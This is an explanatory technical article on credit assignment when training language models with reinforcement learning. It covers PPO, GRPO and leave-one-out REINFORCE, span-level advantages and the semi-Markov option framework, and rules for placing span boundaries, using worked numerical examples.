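# Splitting language-model outputs into decision steps for credit assignment in reinforcement learning

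## Why one reward for a whole response is hard to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a checker grades the result, and the training algorithm makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text, often on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The grade usually covers the whole response, which can run to thousands of words, and does not show which parts helped, did nothing or did harm. Working out how each part contributed to the grade is called the credit assignment problem. One family of methods tackles it by cutting the response into pieces and estimating how much each piece changed the chance of success.

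Suppose a model is asked how far a bird flies if it travels back and forth at 40 km/h between two cyclists until they meet. The cyclists start 60 km apart and ride towards each other at 14 and 16 km/h. The model writes the six lines below. The right-hand columns show invented figures for its chance of ending with the correct answer, which was 0.50 before it wrote anything.

| Line | Text | Chance after the line | Change |
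|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cyclists start 60 km apart and ride at 14 and 16 km/h. | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | The bird flies for as long as the cyclists ride, so only the time until they meet matters. | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| 3 | The gap closes by 14 + 16 = 20 km each hour, so they meet after 3 hours. | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 4 | Checking the sum: 14 + 16 is 30, so they meet after 2 hours. | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| 5 | In 2 hours the bird covers 2 × 40 = 80 km. | 1.00 | +0.05 |
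| 6 | The answer is 80 km. | 1.00 | 0 |

The checker compares 80 with the known answer and returns "correct". Because this grade is its only signal, the training algorithm makes all six lines more likely, including the false sum in line 3. Line 2 contains the idea that lets the model avoid adding up infinitely many legs of the bird's flight, but it gets the same credit as line 6. If the model hadn't caught its mistake, the checker would have returned "incorrect", and training would have made the good idea less likely along with the false sum.

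The success of a real solution often depends on only a few of its steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated the chance of success after each step of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps barely changed it. In one example from the paper, only one step mattered, and the model always finished correctly after it.

### The decision process, token by token

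A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. In reinforcement learning, the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the rule that turns the prefix into probabilities is the policy.

States, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next and a reward together make up a Markov decision process, provided that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Text generation meets that condition easily, because the state already contains the whole history and an action just appends a token to it. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

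$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t),$$

and the policy is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The outcome reward $R$ arrives after the last token: 1 for a correct final answer, 0 otherwise. Many reinforcement-learning problems also discount rewards that arrive late. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that a response always ends, so language-model training can do without the discount.

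The value of a prefix is the expected outcome reward if the current model continues from it:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t].$$

With a reward of 0 or 1 this is simply the chance of success, the third column of the table. The advantage of a token is the change in value it brings,

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the value of a finished response is its reward $R$. Textbooks define advantage more generally, as the expected return from taking an action minus the expected return from the state. The two definitions agree here because appending a token involves no chance.

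Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in weights that would make token $a_t$ more likely, and the advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of that change. Using the raw reward $R$ in place of $A_t$ would be equally correct on average. Token probabilities sum to one, so the gradient terms at any given prefix average to zero, and subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient as long as the baseline is fixed before the token is drawn.

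So a single outcome reward does not mislead in the long run. Its trouble is noise. Adding up the advantages along a response gives

$$R - V(x) = A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_T,$$

which means that an algorithm crediting every token with $R - V(x)$ hands each one its own advantage plus everybody else's. The foreign contributions cancel only over many responses. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the same difficulty for robots: the effect of an action is mixed up with the effects of past and future actions, and the noise gets worse as the task gets longer. Putting the true advantage in the formula gives almost the lowest noise possible, they note, but nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

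### An estimate at every token: PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, normally estimates advantages with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the value of any prefix. Write $\hat V$ for its predictions. The simplest estimate is the change in prediction across one token, $\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, with $R$ standing in for the prediction once the response is complete. Generalized advantage estimation, the method in the 2015 paper's title, adds up this change and the later ones with shrinking weights:

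$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\delta_T .$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which has little noise but includes every error the critic makes. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - \hat V(s_t)$, which is noisy but right on average, however bad the critic is.

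If each line of the bird problem counts as a single action and the critic is perfect, the false sum in line 3 gets a credit of −0.30 at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$ it gets 1 − 0.90 = +0.10, because this response happened to recover. Six in ten responses recover from that point, so the average credit at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (−0.90) = −0.30. The two settings give the same credit on average, but $\lambda = 1$ needs many more samples to estimate it accurately.

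That would favour a low $\lambda$ if critics were good, but the evidence on language models mostly favours a high one. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward dropped steadily as $\lambda$ fell. A $\lambda$ below 1 also weakens the final reward over long responses. The weight on that reward at token $t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}$, so with the common setting of 0.95, a token 100 places from the end receives about 0.6% of it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, therefore train the critic with $\lambda = 1$ and keep 0.95 for the policy, where less noise still speeds up learning. *VAPO* (2025) also sets $\lambda$ separately for the critic and the policy, while *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), a study of agents playing puzzles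 and shopping online, uses 1 throughout. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO resembles an outcome-reward method in that every token gets the same $R$, minus a baseline for its own prefix.

PPO also limits the size of each update. Sampling responses is expensive, so the algorithm takes several training steps on one batch, and the model drifts away from the version that wrote the text. The importance ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ measures that drift, and PPO maximizes the average of

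$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gains nothing from raising a positive-advantage token's probability by more than 20%, or from lowering a negative-advantage token's probability by more than 20%. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested this clipping rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, while training with no limit averaged −0.39. Language models may need clipping less, since it took effect less than 5% of the time in the preference-training runs of Ahmadian and colleagues.

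The drawback of this approach is that it needs a critic, which is usually about as large as the model itself. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic's memory needs at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, and its predictions are often poor on long reasoning.

### One number per response: GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with two arguments: a second large network is a heavy burden, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares them:

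$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ then receives the same $\hat A_i$, inside the clipped objective that PPO uses.

If four of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The correct responses therefore get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and the incorrect ones get −1. If the bird solution is one of the correct four, every token in it gets +1, including the "20" in line 3. With only one correct response out of eight, the formula gives +2.65 to the success and −0.38 to each failure, so a success has more influence when it is rare. When all eight responses get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one success and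 one failure.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE, usually shortened to RLOO, is a close relative. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, which multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability. The leave-one-out version subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

In the same group of eight, RLOO compares a correct response with the other seven, three of which are correct, and gives it an advantage of 1 − 3/7, or about +0.57. An incorrect response gets about −0.57. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Including it would multiply every advantage by $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8. RLOO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Shen and colleagues identify that division as what distinguishes GRPO from similar methods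 and as a source of statistical bias.

Both methods use the group to estimate how hard the prompt is for the current model. This estimates $V(x)$, the value before the first token, but not how the value changed during the response.

Ahmadian and colleagues make a reasonable case for treating the whole response as one action. They argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary because only the finished text receives a real reward, and their RLOO runs beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. However, those runs produced summaries and chat replies, and Zhang (2026) estimates in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that responses in that kind of training are typically about 500 tokens long. Developers have since used whole-response credit for much longer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training its specialist models with GRPO, and *One to More, More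 to One* (2026) chooses leave-one-out advantages for software-engineering agents, arguing that a critic would have to predict values across a mix of intermediate tool states.

### Why length matters

How much harder does a longer response make the problem? For a 0-or-1 reward there is an exact answer. The value of a prefix is always the average of the values one token later, so the advantages along a response are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the reward. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$,

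$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_1^2 + A_2^2 + \dots + A_T^2\big] = p(1-p).$$

With a pass/fail reward and success probability $p$, the expected squared advantages of all the tokens in a response sum to $p(1-p)$. This is at most one quarter at any length, so the average per token shrinks as responses get longer. At $p = 0.5$, a token's typical (root-mean-square) advantage is about 0.016 in a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.0035 in one of 20,000. Whole-response credit gives every token ±0.5, before any division by the standard deviation. A typical token's own contribution is therefore about 3% of the credit it receives in the shorter response and 0.7% in the longer one. By this rough measure, the number of samples needed to detect a typical token's effect grows in proportion to length.

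The calculation somewhat overstates the damage. Where the model is almost certain of the next token, the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero, so wrong credit there barely changes the model. Pretraining leaves most of the probability on a few tokens at each step, and Ahmadian and colleagues argue that noise is therefore a smaller problem for language models than for models trained from scratch.

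Still, responses have grown much longer. *DeepSeekMath* capped them at 1,024 tokens in 2024. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports about 12,100 tokens per answer on a set of reasoning puzzles before training and 7,700 after. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a small model trained partly for brevity, gives 15,182 tokens on programming problems, down from 25,905. DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, averages about 23,000 on a hard mathematics contest, according to Zhang. Some training continues at the 2024 scale. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models in *PocketRL* (2026), a project that fits on one graphics card, average roughly 600 to 670 tokens on competition mathematics.

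Agents, which alternate between writing and using tools, produce even longer outputs. Zhang puts their runs at 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens and cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *WAR* (2026), a study of how to speed up agent training, reports tens of thousands of tokens for similar work. At either length, one wrong command near the start of a failed run gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible commands after it.

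The model also controls the length of its response by choosing when to stop, and training on outcomes can make responses longer. In the trillion-parameter runs of *Ring-Zero* (2026), responses kept growing even on easy questions that the model had answered correctly on its first attempt. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average length but increased reward only marginally. Length penalties can limit this growth, but credit is still spread uniformly across each response.

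A span is a run of consecutive tokens, shorter than the whole response, that the algorithm treats as one action. A response contains far fewer spans than tokens, so it becomes practical to estimate the value before and after each span, and a line like the false sum can get its own score. The other remedy is process supervision, which trains on judgements of the intermediate steps, made by people or a trained scorer, as well as or instead of the final result.

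## Defining spans as states and actions

Moving from tokens to spans leaves the model, the text and the reward unchanged. It changes only the points at which the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose some rule cuts a response into $K$ spans $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The state $S_k$ is the prefix at the boundary where span $k$ begins, the action is the span itself, and the transition appends it:

$$S_1 = x, \qquad S_{k+1} = (S_k, z_k).$$

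No reward arrives until the last span ends, when the checker returns $R$. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, set out this process for models that reason about images as well as text. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, work on mathematics problems and score each span by the change in value across it:

$$A_k^{\text{span}} = V(S_{k+1}) - V(S_k), \qquad \text{with } V(S_{K+1}) = R.$$

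Here $V$ is the same function as in the token-level process, and placing a boundary at a prefix does not alter its value.

In a 120-token response split into four spans, the model's chance of success might be 0.50 at the prompt, 0.55 after the first span, 0.25 after the second and 0.75 after the third.

| Span | Tokens | Value before | Advantage if the answer is correct | Advantage if it is incorrect |
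|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sum | 120 | | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The final answer affects only the credit of span 4. Span 2 receives −0.30 even if the model recovers, and the ten tokens of span 3 receive +0.50 even if the model then gets the answer wrong. An outcome-reward method that subtracts the prompt's value would give all 120 tokens +0.50 if the final answer is correct and −0.50 if it is wrong.

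### Options and semi-Markov decision processes

Multi-step actions are much older than language models. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) wanted agents to plan a journey without planning every muscle movement. They called a multi-step action an option and defined it by three components. The initiation set contains the states where the agent may start the option. The internal policy picks the low-level actions while the option runs. The termination condition gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches. For example, a robot's door-opening option can start wherever there is a door, reaches for the knob and turns it, and ends once the door is open.

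Options take varying amounts of time, so an agent that chooses among them faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which the next state and the time needed to reach it depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Sutton and colleagues prove that choosing among a fixed set of options in any Markov decision process gives a semi-Markov decision process, so existing learning methods can treat an option like any other action.

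*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition of an option to text. Its initiation set is every possible prefix and its internal policy is the language model itself, so only the termination rule is left to choose. The rule might end a span at a line break, after fifty tokens or at the end of a code block. Sutton and colleagues allow the rule to depend on everything since the option began, which a fifty-token limit requires, but not on anything that comes later.

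A robot may choose between options such as opening a door and returning to its charger, but a language model has only one option at each boundary, which is to write until the rule ends the span. An option with no alternatives always has an advantage of zero. Span methods therefore treat each possible span as a separate action. If spans end at line breaks, the available actions are all the lines the model could write next, and the model's token probabilities determine how likely each one is.

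The varying duration also stops mattering once training drops the discount. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, a study of tool use, start from the general semi-Markov formula for the credit of one action,

$$r_k + \gamma^{\tau_k} V(S_{k+1}) - V(S_k),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward received during the span, $\tau_k$ is its length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the discount. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, this reduces to the change in value for every span but the last, whose credit is $R - V(S_K)$. The process is then an ordinary Markov decision process with long actions, which is what Gao and colleagues call it. A discount of 0.99 per token would multiply the value after the 60-token span by about 0.55 and penalize that span just for being long.

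Longer actions can speed up learning, but they don't raise the best achievable result, because single steps can reproduce anything a longer action does. Sutton and colleagues showed the gain in speed on a grid of four rooms, where the task was to reach a particular doorway. After two rounds of planning, every square had an accurate value when the planner used options that led from room to room, while most squares still had their starting value of zero when it used single-square moves. Splitting a language model's output into spans likewise doesn't change which responses it can write, since it still samples one token at a time, so any benefit from spans has to come from better credit during training.

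### One objective for every partition

The probability of a span is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid S_k) = \sum_{t \in z_k} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Adding up the spans gives the log-probability of the whole response, wherever the cuts fall. The expected reward $J(\theta)$ is an average over whole responses, so it doesn't depend on the cuts either. In the gradient, the partition determines only which advantage multiplies each token's term:

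$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k^{\text{span}} \sum_{t \in z_k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

If every span is one token long, the formula is the token-level policy gradient. If the whole response is a single span, its advantage is $R - V(x)$, and the formula is outcome-reward training with the prompt's value as a baseline. Chai and colleagues describe their method as covering the range from token-level PPO to methods such as leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO. The equivalence holds for the plain policy gradient, but clipping, or dividing by a group's standard deviation, changes the objective in ways that can depend on the partition.

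Shorter spans make credit less noisy, because each token receives its own advantage plus the unrelated advantages of the other tokens in its span. The expected squared advantages of spans sum to $p(1-p)$, as those of tokens do. At $p = 0.5$, a response of 20 spans has a typical span advantage of about 0.11, compared with 0.5 for whole-response credit. If the response is 1,000 tokens long, a typical token's own advantage is about 14% of the credit it receives, compared with about 3% under whole-response credit.

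Treating each token as its own span would eliminate this noise, but the algorithm would then need an accurate value at every position. In the 120-token example, token-level credit needs 120 values, while span-level credit needs four. The drawback of span-level credit is that every token in a span receives the same credit. If a single wrong sign caused the whole loss in span 2, the other 59 tokens in that span would still receive −0.30.

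### Span advantages add up to the outcome

Like token advantages, span advantages sum to $R - V(x)$. The sum telescopes, because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the example,

$$(0.55 - 0.50) + (0.25 - 0.55) + (0.75 - 0.25) + (R - 0.75) = R - 0.50.$$

Kumar and colleagues conclude that span-level credit redistributes a fixed total instead of adding to it. The total counts each span once, regardless of length. When the example response is correct, its spans' credits sum to +0.50, but training makes 60 of its 120 tokens less likely because they are in the harmful span.

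The credits would have the same sum even if the intermediate values were wrong, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual credits are right. Suppose a critic predicts 0.45 before span 3 when the true value is 0.25. The credits become +0.05, −0.10, +0.30 and +0.25, which still sum to +0.50, but 0.20 of credit has moved from span 3, which rescued the solution, to span 2, which damaged it. An error in the value at any interior boundary raises the credit of one adjacent span and lowers the other's by the same amount.

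### Why the gradient is right on average

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The value of a prefix is a martingale as long as the current model writes the continuation, because it equals the average of the values one token later. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) proves this for any finished-text score with a finite average. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it in terms of credit, as an expected advantage of zero for the next token at any prefix. The expected advantage of a span is also zero if the rule for ending the span depends only on the text so far. Span 4 of the example starts at a value of 0.75. It gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, so its average change is zero.

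An advantage therefore measures how a span compares with what the model would otherwise have written. A step that the model takes every time has an advantage of zero, however necessary it is, because the value before the step already includes its effect. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) argues that deriving an answer repeatedly raises the chance of success, while trying candidates one by one mostly brings much weaker gains. But these gains appear only while the model might still have done something worse, and they shrink as the model comes to use the better strategy consistently.

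*TPPO* (2026) shows that the change in value across a token is a Bayesian update, and the same argument applies to spans. The odds of success after a span equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely the span is in a successful continuation as in a failed one. Span 3 moves the value from 0.25 to 0.75, so the odds go from 1:3 to 3:1, which means its exact text is nine times as likely in a successful continuation. Span 2 is about 3.7 times as likely in a failed continuation as in a successful one.

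The martingale property also shows why span advantages give an unbiased gradient. Write $G_k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid S_k)$ for the direction that makes span $k$ more likely. The basic policy gradient multiplies each of these by the final reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k R\, G_k\Big].$$

Once span $k$ has ended, $G_k$ is fixed, and the reward averaged over all continuations is $V(S_{k+1})$. Replacing $R$ by that average leaves the expectation unchanged:

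$$\mathbb{E}[R\, G_k] = \mathbb{E}[V(S_{k+1})\, G_k].$$

As with single tokens, the probabilities of all the spans the model could write sum to one, so $V(S_k)$ can serve as a baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(S_k)\, G_k] = 0.$$

Subtracting this from the previous line gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k A_k^{\text{span}}\, G_k\Big].$$

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for robots whose actions come in chunks. The identity assumes exact values for the model that wrote the text. It also assumes that each boundary depends only on text already written, such as a line break or a fixed number of tokens.

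### Boundaries that depend on later text

Some methods set span boundaries only after the response is complete. Gao and colleagues rank all the positions in a response by how uncertain the model was about the next token, and cut at a top percentage of them. Whether position 40 is a boundary therefore depends on the text after it, since a passage around position 300 where the model was more uncertain can push position 40 below the cutoff. One of the rules Chai and colleagues tried also depends on later text, because it parses the entire sequence to group words by grammatical structure.

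Such a rule breaks both steps of the derivation. If responses with a boundary at position 40 are less likely to have a confused ending, their average reward differs from the value of the prefix there. The probabilities of the possible spans also no longer have to sum to one, because the same string may count as a span before one continuation and not before another. The advantages still telescope to $R - V(x)$, so checking their sum does not reveal either problem.

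In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a policy picks action 0 or action 1 with equal probability, and a separate coin toss decides success. The action has no effect on success, so the correct gradient is zero. The gradient term is +1/2 for action 1 and −1/2 for action 0, and the reward minus its baseline is +1/2 for success and −1/2 for failure. The product is +1/4 for two of the four equally likely combinations and −1/4 for the other two, so they cancel. If the rule places the boundary before the action and discards the feedback after it whenever the policy picks action 1 and fails, the −1/4 from that combination disappears. The expected gradient then rises from 0 to 1/16, and training favours action 1 even though it has no effect on success.

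The same thing can happen with span advantages. Suppose the first token of a response is A or B and has no effect on success, while the second token decides the outcome with even odds. Suppose also that the rule cuts between them only when the first token is A and the response fails. A then gets +0.50 after a success and 0 after a failure, while B gets +0.50 and −0.50, so training favours A. If the rule also cut after B when the response failed, both tokens would receive the same inflated credit and the errors would cancel. The size of the bias thus depends on how differently the rule places cuts after each alternative, which is hard to predict without measuring it.

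A biased gradient can still be worth using if it is much less noisy. Zhao and colleagues show that discarding feedback improves the gradient estimate from $n$ independent samples only if it reduces the variance of a single sample by more than $n$ times the squared bias. In their coin-toss example, the hindsight rule helps in batches of up to four attempts and hurts in batches of six or more. Real training uses far larger batches (Kumar and colleagues use 1,280 responses per step), so even a small bias could outweigh the reduction in noise.

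A search found no published measurements of this bias in language-model training. Zhao and colleagues outline a test that applies the boundary rule to successive prefixes, so that the rule can't use later events, and compares the resulting boundaries and gradients with those of the hindsight rule.

Indirect evidence suggests that hindsight rules can still be useful. The robot method of Zhao and colleagues picks its boundaries from complete recordings of failed attempts, and it raised average success on seven simulated tasks from 65.0% to 68.6%. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) have a second model read successful and failed runs and pick one span of a successful run that may have led to its success. Sampling new continuations from just before and just after that span gives an unbiased estimate of its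 advantage, but they note that the full update is still not an unbiased policy gradient. Their method beat GRPO by a relative 9.9% and 7.1% on average at two model sizes. Neither result separates the harm from the bias from the benefit of better-placed credit.

A rule based on uncertainty can easily avoid the bias. The model's uncertainty about the next token depends only on the prefix, so an algorithm can set a threshold before sampling and cut wherever the uncertainty exceeds it. The number of spans then varies between responses, but no boundary depends on later text.

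### The definition accepts any partition

These derivations don't require a span to be a sentence, a line or a step of reasoning. A rule that cuts every 37 tokens, often in the middle of a word, gives the same objective, total credit and unbiased gradient as one that cuts between complete thoughts. Guo and colleagues explicitly allow any partition "without requiring semantic completeness". Gao and colleagues argue instead that updates should follow coherent steps because reasoning has that structure. A cut is useful if it separates text that helped from text that hurt. Only experiments can show whether meaningful boundaries do this better than arbitrary ones.

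Kumar and colleagues tested boundary placement on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using search and a calculator. They compared boundaries at tool calls with the same number of boundaries at line breaks or at random tokens, and retrained the critic each time. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0% with tool boundaries, 43.6% with line breaks and 42.2% with random positions. The line-break and random versions also stopped giving separate credit for writing a query and for extracting the answer from its results, which could explain part of the gap. But a version that kept the tool boundaries and merged those two credits still scored 46.0%, so this probably doesn't explain all of it. Line breaks, the more meaningful of the two text-based choices, beat random positions by only 1.4 points. The larger gain came from placing boundaries where new information entered the prefix,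 which doesn't happen in a response written without tools.

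## Choosing where to cut the response

A good rule for placing boundaries uses few of them to isolate the places where the value changes. If the chance of success stays constant throughout a passage, extra boundaries there only make the algorithm estimate the same value repeatedly.

The practical number of boundaries depends on how a method estimates the value at each one. Some methods sample continuations from every boundary, so each extra boundary means generating more text. Guo and colleagues sample nine continuations per boundary on short problems, and at that rate a response with 300 boundaries would need 2,700. A critic can predict the value at every boundary in one pass over the response, so extra boundaries add almost no computation.

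### Line breaks and prompted steps

The simplest rule ends a span at every line break. It works best when the model writes one step per line, and Kazemnejad and colleagues used it to split mathematics solutions. Gao and colleagues also tested a variant in which they prompted the model to label its reasoning "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and treated each labelled step as a span. Splitting at line breaks needs no extra computation and keeps the gradient unbiased.

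Both rules depend on layout. A model may put a whole derivation on one line or spread one formula over five, and its formatting may change during training. Lines also don't always match the points where the outcome is still undecided. Guo and colleagues give the example of a problem about a woman who sells 20 cypress trees, 600 pines and 24 maples. On the second line of its solution, the model multiplied the price of a maple by 600 instead of 24, and on the third it multiplied the price of a pine by 24 instead of 600. The third line is wrong, but the model gave every token in it a probability of at least 0.9, presumably because it had already swapped the numbers. The error began at the digit 6 on the second line, where the model's prediction was uncertain, so a new value estimate after the third line would barely change.

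### Fixed token counts

A fixed-count rule ends a span after every $n$ tokens. The boundaries don't depend on layout or content, so they are set before the model writes anything. Guo and colleagues use this rule to compare alternative spans that start from the same prefix, since equal lengths make the comparison fair. They cut grade-school solutions after 30 and 60 tokens and long competition solutions after 600 and 1,200, and the remaining tokens form the last span.

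Chai and colleagues use much shorter spans of five tokens for summaries and chat, and ten tokens for code. They also tried random lengths, taken from a shuffled list that contains 2, 3, 5 and 10 three times each. These spans cover 60 tokens, and any remaining text goes into one long final span.

Short fixed-length spans waste effort in predictable text, because the value barely changes from the start of a span to its end. Guo and colleagues therefore use a different rule for short solutions. They are less concerned about this problem with long spans, since a model is rarely near-certain of hundreds of tokens in a row. However, long spans are more likely to mix good steps with bad ones.

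### Grammar and perplexity

Chai and colleagues also tested cuts at grammatical boundaries. A parser turns the finished response into a tree, with sentences at the top, phrases below them and words at the bottom. The algorithm follows each branch down until it reaches a unit of fewer than five tokens, and makes that unit a span. A single-token unit, such as a comma, joins the span before it. For Python code, they used a Python parser.

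Besides needing the whole response in advance, this rule needs text that a parser can handle, and it is doubtful whether mathematical working qualifies. The parser also splits text differently from the model, and where the splits don't match, the algorithm reverts to ordinary token-level PPO.

Their perplexity rule needs no parser. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise so far. The rule starts a new span whenever perplexity rises, which happens when a token is more surprising than the average token before it. The cutoff therefore changes over the course of a response. If a response opens with unusual words, the average is high, and later tokens need to be more surprising to start a new span.

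### Unlikely tokens

A token's probability limits how much it can change the value. Suppose the model samples a token that had probability $p$. Write $V'$ for the value after it and $\bar V$ for the average value after the alternatives. The value before the token is $pV' + (1-p)\bar V$, so its advantage is

$$A = V' - \big[pV' + (1-p)\bar V\big] = (1-p)(V' - \bar V).$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, values lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage of a token with probability $p$ is at most $1-p$ in absolute value. A token with probability 0.99 therefore changes the chance of success by at most 0.01.

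The same limit applies to a span if $p$ is the probability of its exact text. Thirty tokens with probability 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.74, so together they could change the value by up to 0.26, even though each one is predictable. An unlikely token may not matter, since it may be a harmless synonym for the expected word.

Guo and colleagues build a rule on this connection. They call every token with a probability below a threshold, 0.9 in their experiments, a cutpoint. For a response with $K$ spans, they choose the boundaries that minimize

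$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\,\mathcal{U} \cap [t_k, t_{k+1})\,\big|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of cutpoint positions and $t_k$ is the first position of span $k$. The term inside the sum is the squared number of cutpoints in a span, so crowding is costly. Dividing 12 cutpoints among three spans as 4, 4 and 4 gives a total of 48, while 10, 1 and 1 gives 102. The best solution puts the same number in every span.

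Fixing the number of spans $K$ requires counting all the cutpoints first, so the boundaries depend on later text. The experiments mostly avoid this by fixing the number of cutpoints per span, usually at five, and letting the number of spans vary. A small dependence remains if the boundary falls just before an unlikely token, as it does before the wrong "600" in the tree problem, because the algorithm can't place the boundary until that token has been sampled. Ending the span just after the unlikely token would remove this dependence.

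### Positions where the model is uncertain

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before it picks a token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when the model is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and about 1.79 when six are.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) start a new span wherever the entropy of the next-token prediction exceeds 1.75. They reason that the first token of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest. They compute entropy with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which keeps the rule stable, but the boundaries still follow the old model's uncertainty after the trained model has changed.

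Gao and colleagues instead cut at the 30% of positions with the highest entropy in each response. They expect value to change at these positions because several continuations are plausible there and may lead to different outcomes. Using a percentage keeps the number of boundaries per token the same across responses, whereas a fixed entropy threshold would give hesitant responses more boundaries than confident ones.

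### Interim answers

Reasoning models often state an answer and then continue to check or revise it. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ends a span at each stated answer, whether or not the answer has changed. Its algorithm finds these answers by searching the response for boxed results and phrases such as "the answer is". It then compares each one with the known correct answer, and gives the span positive credit if they match and negative credit if they don't. Repeated confirmations of a correct answer get less and less credit, so that the model doesn't learn to keep rechecking.

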